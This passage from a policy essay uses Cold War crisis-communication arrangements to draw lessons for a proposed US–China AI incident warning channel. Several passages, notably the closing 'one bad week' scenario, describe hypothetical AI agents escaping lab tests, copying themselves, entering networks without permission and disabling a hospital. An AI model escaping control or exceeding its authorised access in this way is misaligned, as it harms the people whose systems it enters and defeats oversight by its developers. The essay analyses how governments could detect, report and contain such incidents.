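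| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous behaviour by ships or aircraft at sea | Naval officers | Reviewed once a year |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Notices that other agreements require | US State Department and the Soviet, later Russian, defence ministry | Tested every two hours; over 1,000 Russian messages a year until 2023 |

### How each one worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency" in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, Washington had in mind a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

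According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the hotline began as a teleprinter link between the Pentagon and the Kremlin, rather than a telephone line, because written messages gave leaders time to read a translation and think before replying. Neither government has published a full list of its uses. The best-documented use was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged 20 messages. Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* notes that the Soviet side began most of these exchanges.

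President Johnson used the hotline to assure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire. But Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller (2020) concludes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a hotline can calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what leaders send. Leaders can also ignore it, as Johnson and Kosygin did in the tense weeks before that war.

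The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires each government to tell the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must also report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or someone interferes with those systems, and must give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, each government decides for itself whether to contact the other.

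It is unclear how often either side has acted under the 1971 agreement, but the Soviet response to one accident was the kind it was meant to produce. On 3 October 1986, leaking fuel exploded in a missile tube aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads near Bermuda. Moscow informed Washington immediately, and Reagan thanked Gorbachev for doing so. The National Security Archive (2016) credits the approaching Reykjavik summit and the lessons of Chernobyl, where secrecy had badly damaged the Soviet Union's reputation earlier that year. The agreement may therefore have had little to do with Moscow's decision.

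Soviet leaders worried that the Americans would salvage the submarine and study its design, until the head of the navy told them the design was out of date. An AI company reporting that its newest model had escaped would have more to hide, because that model's design would be current.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent problem. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. Smith reports in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the rules in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Surveillance ships had to keep a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridges, and they had to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. According to the Federation of American Scientists, naval attachés in the two capitals passed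 on complaints, and delegations met annually to review the year's incidents.

In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The agreement reduced incidents but did not end them. A history by the naval historian David Winkler lists over 300 reportable American incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to a review by Bogart (2018).

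The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers began with US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, whose working group wanted offices that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss nuclear doctrine. The US and Soviet governments agreed to a narrower role, in which the centres exchange notices that other agreements require, such as warnings of missile launches. The centres sent and received 1,800 messages in the first year. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, explain that the narrow role was useful because the notices follow fixed formats that the governments have approved in advance, so staff can send them without asking a minister to make a phone call.

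The centres can also carry unplanned messages. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut its normal link to the Russian military. The United States was raising its military alert level to DEFCON 3 and feared that Russia would misread the move. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

### Four crises

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides, and their fleets crowded the eastern Mediterranean. The American and Soviet leaders used the hotline, and the two navies held their next annual review as usual. But Washington also raised its forces to DEFCON 3 without first explaining the step to Moscow, partly because it wanted Soviet leaders to notice. A direct line was available, as it was in 2001, but Washington did not want to reassure Moscow.

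Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline to send Moscow the toughest message of his presidency. The hotline thus survived the crisis, serving as a channel for protest as well as a safeguard. The naval review due in Moscow on 12 May 1980 was at greater risk. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea that April. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting.

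A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against delaying the review. He warned that the Soviets might claim Washington had broken the agreement and insist on renegotiating it. He also noted that the review was where the navy was supposed to complain about incidents like this one. His superiors agreed. The Americans went to Moscow but protested by refusing the lavish entertainment outside the capital, which annoyed their hosts. The Soviet officers kept saying that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks survived, and a Soviet delegation came to Washington in 1981, where its outings included a home and garden store in Virginia.

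On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. A month earlier, US and Soviet officials had opened talks in Moscow on adding fax machines to the hotline. They met again in January 1984 and reached agreement that July. The naval review also took place in 1984. This is decent evidence that these arrangements were kept separate from the wider relationship, although the shootdown did not immediately stop the arms talks in Geneva either.

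The killing of Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer shot by a Soviet sentry in East Germany on 24 March 1985, did disrupt the naval review. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler says Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger responded by postponing that year's review from May to November. But *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the time, says that Weinberger cancelled the social events, over the navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state, and that the Soviets then withdrew. The editorial is more detailed and appeared two weeks after the meeting should have begun, so it is probably right about who pulled out. Similar restrictions in 1980 had caused only irritation, however, which suggests that both governments were more willing to quarrel in 1985.

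Weinberger wanted an apology and compensation for Nicholson's family, but Moscow refused both, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In separate talks, American and Soviet generals agreed that each sentry would carry a card listing the other side's authorised vehicles, with instructions to report them rather than use deadly force. The naval review had resumed months before that agreement, so interrupting it does not seem to have won Washington anything.

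### The centres after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a larger shock than any of these, but at first it barely affected the centres. Most of the messages they exchanged with Moscow were about New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 notices under the treaty and received 891, roughly as many as in earlier years, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

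In February 2023 Moscow suspended New START and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine's defence before it would return. The following month Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there would be "no notifications at all", even when reporters asked about missile tests, the Jamaica Observer (2023) reported. Moscow nevertheless kept a separate 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches. Washington went on sending New START notices voluntarily until June, hoping Moscow would reciprocate.

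Later in 2023 the two centres were still testing the line every two hours, but American officials expected Russian notices to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, according to TIME. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, thinks the centres have reduced the risk of accidental war. She and Zhukov concede that the absence of such a war does not prove this. The centres' record is better evidence that governments will keep a line of communication open than that the line prevents disaster.

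### Do they survive because they limit no weapons?

Agreements that would have reduced or capped weapons often did worse in the same years. In June 1979 Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put it aside, and the Senate never approved it. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles as the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. They then refused to set a date for further talks on long-range weapons.

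Gorbachev later used linkage within arms control. Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that, at Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev had tied every nuclear agreement to stopping the American missile defence programme. The two governments kept negotiating over the risk reduction centres during this dispute and signed an agreement on them in September 1987.

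Accident-prevention agreements might survive crises better than arms control because they require less of governments. A government can follow rules for passing ships without giving up any ships or wondering whether the other side is hiding missiles, and the US Senate did not have to ratify the hotline or the naval agreement. The best comparison is from after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Carter shelved SALT II but the US Navy still attended its scheduled meeting in Moscow. Russia later stopped sending notices tied to weapons limits through the nuclear risk reduction centres, but kept sending those on missile launches.

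But the 1972 US–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences survived the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1983 shootdown of a Korean airliner, and lasted until Washington withdrew in 2002. Both governments also largely observed SALT II's limits for several years, although the treaty was never ratified. SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate before the invasion of Afghanistan, and the 1983 missile talks broke down over the missiles under negotiation, so neither failure is a clear example of linkage.

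The exception from China is more troubling. The US–China maritime talks limited no weapons, yet Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022. An arrangement without limits is therefore easier to keep, but a government may still abandon it. It probably also helps if the arrangement is already working when the crisis comes, as the hotline and the naval reviews were. SALT II, by contrast, still needed a vote, and the AI incident channel still needs staff and a threshold.

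### The maritime agreement and the defence hotline

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Winkler, who advised the US delegation, writes that the Americans kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. The agreement copied the US–Soviet model's annual meetings and private discussions but omitted its system of signals between ships. Twenty-one Pacific navies filled that gap by adopting a code at a meeting China hosted in 2014. Later that year the two defence ministers agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons or fire-control radar at each other's ships. Rules for aircraft followed in 2015.

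On paper, the United States and China have most of the risk-reduction arrangements that the United States and the Soviet Union had. One contributor to the Wilson Center's *Lessons of the Cold War in the Pacific* thought the 1998 agreement and the 2014 code could together work as well as the 1972 rules.

Winkler thinks the legal form is part of the problem. The Soviet agreement bound the two governments, whereas the agreements with China are between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. He recommends an agreement between the governments. That might help, but China's leaders can also suspend agreements they made themselves, as they did with climate cooperation in 2022.

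The two countries also have direct lines between their leaders, which began working in June 1998 during Bill Clinton's visit to China, and between their defence ministries, which opened in 2008. In April 2001, before the defence hotline existed, a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided near Hainan, and American officials complained that their Chinese counterparts did not take calls for hours. In February 2023, with the hotline in place, Beijing declined Lloyd Austin's request to talk after the balloon incident. China's defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

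These failures may have different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to decide what to say, but in 2023 the refusal was openly a protest. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 and restored it in late 2023, and that the two sides then used it little. China's public notice of August 2022 did not list the hotline, so Beijing either suspended it without an announcement or just stopped answering.

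Gottemoeller and Zhukov suspect that China's government is uncomfortable with routine messages that senior leaders do not supervise. Yet China exchanges missile launch notices with Russia. In 1997 it also accepted an agreement with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours that limited forces near their shared borders and provided for four inspections a year. Chinese officials can therefore operate a routine arrangement with a government they trust more than Washington. This supports Beijing's claim that practical cooperation depends on the wider relationship, though that dependence is awkward for a safeguard meant for rivals.

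### The dispute over patrols

China has a more specific objection to rules for safe encounters, which is that they could let the United States continue patrols near its coast at little risk. American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence there, and Beijing wants them to stop. It claims that its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, gives it some control over foreign military activity as well as rights to fish and minerals. In August 2023 China made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, condemning the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower risks.

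Some danger may be useful to China. Admiral Samuel Paparo, quoted by Winkler, believed that Beijing had ordered its forces to create tense situations in the hope that the Americans would leave. If he was right, a meeting where officers agree to fly more carefully would work against Chinese policy.

The United States replies that foreign forces may lawfully operate in these zones because coastal states control the resources there but not navigation. Washington has never ratified the law of the sea convention, which weakens its standing to criticize others, but many states share its reading. Americans also argue that crews deserve protection whichever government is right about the law. The safety argument is strong, since the pilot who died in 2001 was Chinese. But it does not answer the Chinese complaint, because safety rules would let the patrols continue, which is what Washington wants.

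The 1972 agreement mostly avoided this problem because the Soviet Union also wanted its navy to sail freely. But it could not help where Moscow disputed the US Navy's right to be there. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

Some Americans also oppose copying the US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement with China. *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea* (Pedrozo, 2012) quotes an American navy chief who said the two countries already had such an agreement in the international rules for preventing collisions. A summary of Pedrozo's case, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, adds that the Soviet Union had a global navy, whereas he saw China as a regional power that broke its promises. China's navy has since grown and sails much further from home, so the argument that China is only a regional power is weaker than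 it was in 2012.

### Which causes apply to AI

Four features may explain why the naval agreement lasted. Both navies were exposed to the same dangers, the officers who ran the ships also ran the talks, the meetings attracted little publicity, and contact was routine. Because all four were present together, the naval record alone cannot show which mattered most.

| Feature | US–Soviet navies | US–China at sea | US–China on AI, late 2026 |
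|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Yes | No | Partly |
| Run by the people who control the equipment | Yes | Partly | No |
| Low publicity | Yes | No | No |
| Routine use | Yes | Interrupted | Not yet |

The best-supported explanation for why these arrangements survived is that both sides were equally exposed to the risks. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the world, so a captain who harassed the other side in the Mediterranean could expect the same treatment elsewhere. Both navies had complaints and something to give up. Most American encounters with China's forces, by contrast, take place near China, so Beijing has less reason to want them safe. The two sides were also equally exposed to the risks covered by the hotline and the accidents agreement, since a nuclear war that began by mistake would have destroyed both countries.

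Rules at sea protect American patrols off China's coast, but AI warnings would mostly protect Chinese networks as long as the known rogue agents are American. Beijing should therefore value the AI incident channel more than the maritime talks. It could still object that the channel lets American laboratories keep taking risks provided they report the results, much as rules for safe encounters let the patrols continue.

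Naval officers managed the 1972 agreement, and AI has almost no equivalent. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says this partly explains the agreement's success, because the men who discussed the rules might later have to apply them at sea. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Bessent cannot promise to punish an engineer at OpenAI. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist, told VOA that technical staff for the AI channel could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would still be handling reports about systems that private companies control.

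Low publicity made that admiral's candour possible. The US Navy had a stamp for documents that only Americans and Soviets could see. Today a navy is more likely to publish a video of a dangerous interception, which makes an admission humiliating. AI talks and incidents are at least as public, because presidents announce the talks and companies or their victims often disclose incidents before governments do. But the hotline lasted even though it was famous from the beginning, so secrecy probably affects what officials will admit in a meeting more than whether the meeting takes place.

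Test messages reveal faults in a communication link, and regular traffic means that a call does not itself signal alarm. Routine use also ensures that a warning reaches the right people. In January 1995, Norway told Russia's foreign ministry that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached Russia's radar crews. Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian risk reduction centre would have avoided the scare.

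The AI incident channel is not known to have carried any messages of this kind yet, and no treaty requires them. The two governments could test the channel every two hours, as the centres do, but tests would not settle what to do when an AI agent escapes. Moscow's conduct in 2023 shows that a government can keep answering test messages after it has stopped sending the information the other side wants.

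## Ways to make AI talks harder to break off

Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system in New York on 20 September 2026, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later the two governments announced that they would set up the AI incident channel. That speed may explain why so many details are missing. For example, the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two governments can therefore still design the channel, and the talks around it, with the next dispute in mind. A good design gives an angry government ways to protest that do little harm, though it cannot stop a government that is determined to leave the talks from leaving.

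### Who hosts the talks

Trade officials currently host the AI talks, which protects the talks from neglect but exposes them to a collapse of the tariff truce. Talks hosted by diplomats would be less exposed to tariff disputes but more exposed to disputes over Taiwan, because China's foreign ministry also handles those protests. Defence ministries already have crisis lines and know the most about military AI, but they would be the worst hosts for a civilian warning, such as one about a hospital, because Beijing usually stops military contacts first after a US arms sale to Taiwan.

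Paul Triolo's suggestion of using technical staff guards against both kinds of dispute, because engineers don't handle tariffs or missile sales. But they have little authority. They could not order a company to shut down a model or easily reach a president at night. They are also not entirely separate from the disputes. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), and that department also issues the chip controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. These officials would have the authority, but each side might suspect the other's cybersecurity officials of hacking it.

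The best compromise is probably to let trade negotiators arrange the meetings and technical staff run the incident line, so that the line can stay open when the meetings stop. Each government would then have two offices dealing with the other side, and those offices might disagree about what to tell it.

### Scheduled meetings and duty officers

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' maritime safety talks. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful. The maritime talks are an awkward model because Beijing cancelled them in 2022 and they did not resume for 20 months. But they resumed with the same purpose, whereas the Geneva talks, which had no schedule, never had a second round.

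An accident can happen between meetings, so the channel also needs duty officers around the clock. Filling one post takes 168 hours a week, or about five people allowing for holidays. Having an engineer and an interpreter on every shift would take about ten people in each capital. A government can easily afford ten salaries, but few people have both the technical knowledge and the security clearance.

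The officers would need practice. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line "operationally warm". *An International Agreement* would have the two governments announce major training runs and releases to each other in advance. This would keep the line in regular use, but it would also reveal American or Chinese companies' plans to a competitor. Test messages, updated contact lists and short accounts of incidents that are already public would be easier to accept.

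Practice will not help if officers have orders to ignore the hotline. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, warns that mechanisms that exist on paper can go unused, and cites the American defence secretary's unanswered call after the balloon incident. The most useful safeguard may be a standing instruction that lets duty officers receive and acknowledge any warning without asking permission, even when their government has suspended every meeting. Beijing could then cancel a session in protest and still learn that an uncontrolled AI agent was in its networks. It could also withdraw the instruction, but a senior official would have to decide to refuse warnings, which is harder than leaving a call unanswered.

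### Publicity from the leaders

Publicity from the presidents protects talks from officials with other priorities. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the guiding role of diplomacy between heads of state was "irreplaceable", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But such publicity also makes the talks depend on the leaders' political strength. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Publicity also makes cancelling a session a more effective protest.

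Beijing gains little by cancelling quiet expert meetings that few people know about, but few people will notice if the meetings lapse, and members of Congress may suspect that officials are making concessions. The presidents could approve a calendar once a year and let officials hold the meetings without press conferences. Modest aims would also help. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Talks that promise only that are less likely to be cancelled for lack of results.

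### Two countries or many

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* favours a bilateral channel because the two countries lead in advanced AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. But either government can close a bilateral channel. A multilateral setting guards against that by giving officials another place to meet, as the UN climate conference did for Kerry and Xie during the 2022 suspension of bilateral climate talks.

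AI has the beginnings of such a setting. Siddiqui and colleagues note that both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks issued at a 2023 summit in Britain, though China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul. Both also contributed to the 2024 interim edition of an international scientific report on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

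In an emergency, however, a larger group is slower and lets more governments see the details of a break-in. Beijing wants the UN to have the main role, but Washington rejects this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. For now the two governments could run a bilateral line but write its notices in a form that other countries could also use, since an American agent may just as easily end up in an Australian network as in a Chinese one.

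### Track II in reserve

Unofficial, or Track II, talks guard against a long suspension of official ones. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Tech Policy Press, it helped prepare the Geneva talks and continued after the official talks lapsed. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust." Brookings is describing its own project, but the dialogue has outlasted Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the 2023 balloon incident and the 2025 tariff war.

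The participants can try out ideas before their governments have settled positions. They sometimes write together, as Sisson and members of both delegations did in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. They can also criticise their own side. A CISS commentary complained that, without a clear public agenda from Beijing, the United States had shaped many of the items proposed for the AI dialogue.

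The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China and Western countries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their warning that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". At a meeting in Beijing, the scientists agreed on red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. China's safety framework of September 2026 covers similar dangers, though that does not prove the scientists influenced it. Scientists can reach agreement partly because they do not have to carry it out. In 2023, for example, they called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

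During a suspension, scholars and engineers could keep the definition of a serious incident up to date, which nobody else would be doing. Officials returning after 20 months would have a draft that fitted the latest models. But Track II participants have no power to act on a warning. Beijing could also tell its scholars to stay home, including those at CISS, which belongs to a state university.

### How the incident channel could run

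Triolo, Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson described parts of a warning system to VOA: reporting by companies, a threshold, technical staff, and a way to reach the leaders. With the gaps filled in, the system could work as follows.

1. An AI company discovers that its agent has entered a system without permission, and tells its own government within hours.
2. Government technical staff compare the report with the agreed threshold and choose an urgent notice, a routine notice or none.
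3. The duty officer sends a short written notice on a fixed form. It gives the time, the networks affected, whether the agent is still running, and how to recognise and block it.
4. The other side's officer acknowledges the notice within, say, 30 minutes. This confirms only that it arrived, without accepting the explanation.
5. Engineers in the affected country check their own records and send questions, which the first government puts to the company.
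6. If the incident touches nuclear command or other critical systems, each government tells its leader at once.
7. The two sides record what they agree happened and review it at their next scheduled meeting.

The victim may discover the break-in first, so either government should also be able to start with a question.

The first step, in which a developer alerts its government to a danger, is the weakest. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early, but have the least incentive to report it. It recommends mandatory reporting. California law requires this for some incidents, but the US federal government would need a national rule or another way to get the reports. For China, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated channels between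 developers and the authorities. It also says companies that rent out computing power could watch their machines for signs of a rogue AI copying itself, which would provide a second source of warning if the developer missed the problem or didn't report it.

Triolo's threshold for a warning is unauthorised access, which comes earlier than Chan's threshold of serious harm. If an agent entered a hospital network on Monday and shut it down on Wednesday, Triolo's threshold would produce a warning on Monday, in time to prevent the damage. It would also produce many more warnings than Chan's, most of them about trivial break-ins.

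Gomez and colleagues offer a way to combine the two. They would send an immediate warning for a short list of events, including the theft of a model and a developer losing control of one, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Health authorities similarly act on a single case of smallpox. California's law, by contrast, counts the theft of a model only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. For other incidents, Gomez and colleagues consider severity, whether harm crosses borders, and whether several small incidents have the same cause. They applied their criteria to ten cases. Under these criteria, five warranted international coordination, two a lesser alert and three no international response. Ten cases are too few to show how often the rules would fail in practice, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

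In one of the five cases, hackers linked to China used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. That case would be very awkward for Washington and Beijing. Gomez and colleagues leave intention out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it quickly. That makes sense for a warning, since a hospital needs help whether or not the attack was deliberate. But if Washington used the line to accuse Beijing of spying, Chinese officers might start treating every message as an accusation. Sisson's distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks suggests a rule that the governments could use the line to ask about any attack but would make their accusations elsewhere.

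Sensitive details are a problem at every step. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by collecting their output, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the accusation groundless. An American company would be reluctant to explain to Chinese engineers how its newest model works. But the engineers need only the addresses the agent used, the accounts it took over and a way to stop it, so the company could withhold the model itself, its full instructions and any list of other weaknesses it can exploit. The governments could also agree not to publish each other's notices, so that neither could use the other's honest report as propaganda.

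*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. That makes the channel easier to accept, but a government could choose not to report its worst accident. Its main reason to report would be the risk that the other side discovered the AI agent involved first and mistook it for an attack.

### Which subjects rivals can discuss safely

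Trump said in September that the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. Bucknall and colleagues studied how rivals can cooperate on safety research without giving away such a lead. They assessed four kinds of work for four risks: that doing it jointly makes AI more capable everywhere, helps a rival catch up, exposes secrets, or gives the rival a chance to do harm.

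| Area | Example | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Details of data centres, or a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little, though it may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | Tools for building stronger models, or a chance to plant a backdoor |
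| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking skill | Methods for getting the most out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols less risky than the other two. This is encouraging for the AI incident channel, which mainly needs a common definition and a form, but less so for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, because a method for testing a model can also improve it. Evaluators learned, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its answers, and developers later built this instruction into some models. Officials could avoid most of the danger by starting with tests for false or biased answers, but they worry more about other abilities.

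A subject can be safe to discuss without both governments wanting to discuss it. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to see where their concerns matched. They found strong overlap on making AI systems reliable and telling users how they work, moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and model evaluations, and weak overlap on information disclosure. The weak overlap on disclosure is a bad sign for a warning system, although what a company tells its users or regulators is different from what one government tells another.

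These findings are already old, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. In the same period, one draft of a Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out. China's framework of September 2026 suggests that the two countries' concerns about dangerous capabilities have since moved closer together.

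Some Americans want the talks to go beyond exchanges. According to Brookings, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, would seek agreements that placed some constraints on AI development in China and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo prefers a "crisis management mechanism". McGuire's agreements could reduce the danger itself, while Triolo's mechanism would mostly help governments respond to it. But limits would require checks that neither side could easily carry out, and each suspected violation would give the other side a reason to leave the talks.

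### Tying the talks to other benefits

The opposite design links AI talks to something both sides would hate to lose, such as the tariff cuts planned under the Board of Trade. For example, the two governments could agree that the cuts would last only as long as both attended two AI sessions a year.

Linking the AI talks to other agreements makes breaks rarer, but more is lost when one happens. Suppose Beijing values the talks at 1 and tariff cuts at 5. If the two are linked, Beijing would lose 6 by leaving the talks, so it would not leave in a protest it values at 3. A payment for each round would deter it in much the same way. But if Washington approves an arms package so large that Beijing values the protest at 8, Beijing leaves anyway and the tariff cuts end too.

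Linking the AI talks to a tariff deal also exposes them to that deal's failure. Suppose the talks have a 30 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, which the link reduces to 10 per cent, but they also end if the tariff deal collapses, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If these risks are independent, the talks have a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, chance of surviving. Their chance of failure is therefore 28 per cent, only two percentage points lower than without the link. If the tariff deal's chance of collapse were above about 22 per cent, the link would make the AI talks more likely to fail.

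Tariffs look like a poor choice by this measure, since the September summit extended the truce by only two months. In November, Alicia Garcia Herrero of Natixis warned that Beijing would destroy the truce if it answered the new chip rules by restoring its controls on rare earths, The Straits Times reported. AI talks that depended on the truce would then have ended too. Farm trade might be steadier. George Chen of The Asia Group called it relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But if farm trade were linked to the AI talks, American farmers would lose sales over a dispute about AI meetings.

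The governments could also make the link one-way, so that leaving the AI talks would end the tariff cuts but a collapse of the tariff cuts would not end the AI talks. In the example, the talks would have a 10 per cent chance of failing if the tariff deal lasted and a 30 per cent chance if it collapsed, or 14 per cent overall. This is much better in theory, though a government furious about tariffs might ignore the rule.

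### One bad week under three designs

Suppose Washington approves the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. Two days later, an AI agent that escaped from a test at an American AI company disables a hospital network in a Chinese city.

Under the first design, the senior trade negotiators run everything and there are no duty officers. On Tuesday Beijing postpones the next AI session and tells its negotiators not to take American calls. On Wednesday the hospital's computers fail, and Chinese officials suspect an American attack timed to coincide with the arms sale. The company works out what happened by noon and tells Washington, but Bessent cannot reach He Lifeng. The explanation arrives through the embassy on Thursday, after Chinese officials have spent a day discussing retaliation. By then the agent may have spread to other hospitals.

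The second design keeps a technical line separate from the meetings. Beijing still postpones the session, but its duty officers have standing permission to receive warnings. An American notice arrives soon after noon, and they acknowledge it within half an hour. Chinese officials may think the notice is a cover story, so it has to include something they can check. If it lists the network addresses the agent used, hospital engineers can search their own records for them and block them. Beijing can then get the hospital working again, though it remains angry about Taiwan and may not believe the escape was an accident.

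Under the third design, both the incident line and the meetings depend on the tariff cuts. After a small arms sale, Beijing would probably protest in some other way to keep the cuts, and Wednesday would go much as it did under the second design. But this arms package is the largest ever. If Beijing decides on Tuesday to give up the cuts, the line closes too, and by Wednesday the two governments face a trade dispute, a Taiwan crisis and a disabled hospital network at once. Governments that deliberately link AI talks to other issues should therefore leave out the incident line.

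Now suppose the agent comes from a Chinese company and the hospital is in Ohio. Beijing, which is angry about the arms sale, now has the information and must decide whether to send a warning, so permission to receive one doesn't help. It would have a selfish reason to send one, since Washington might otherwise believe that China had attacked the hospital in revenge for the sale. But a Chinese official may hesitate to offer the United States help two days after the sale without approval from above. The standing instruction would therefore need to let duty officers send a basic notice on their own authority as well as receive one, which Beijing may find much harder to accept.
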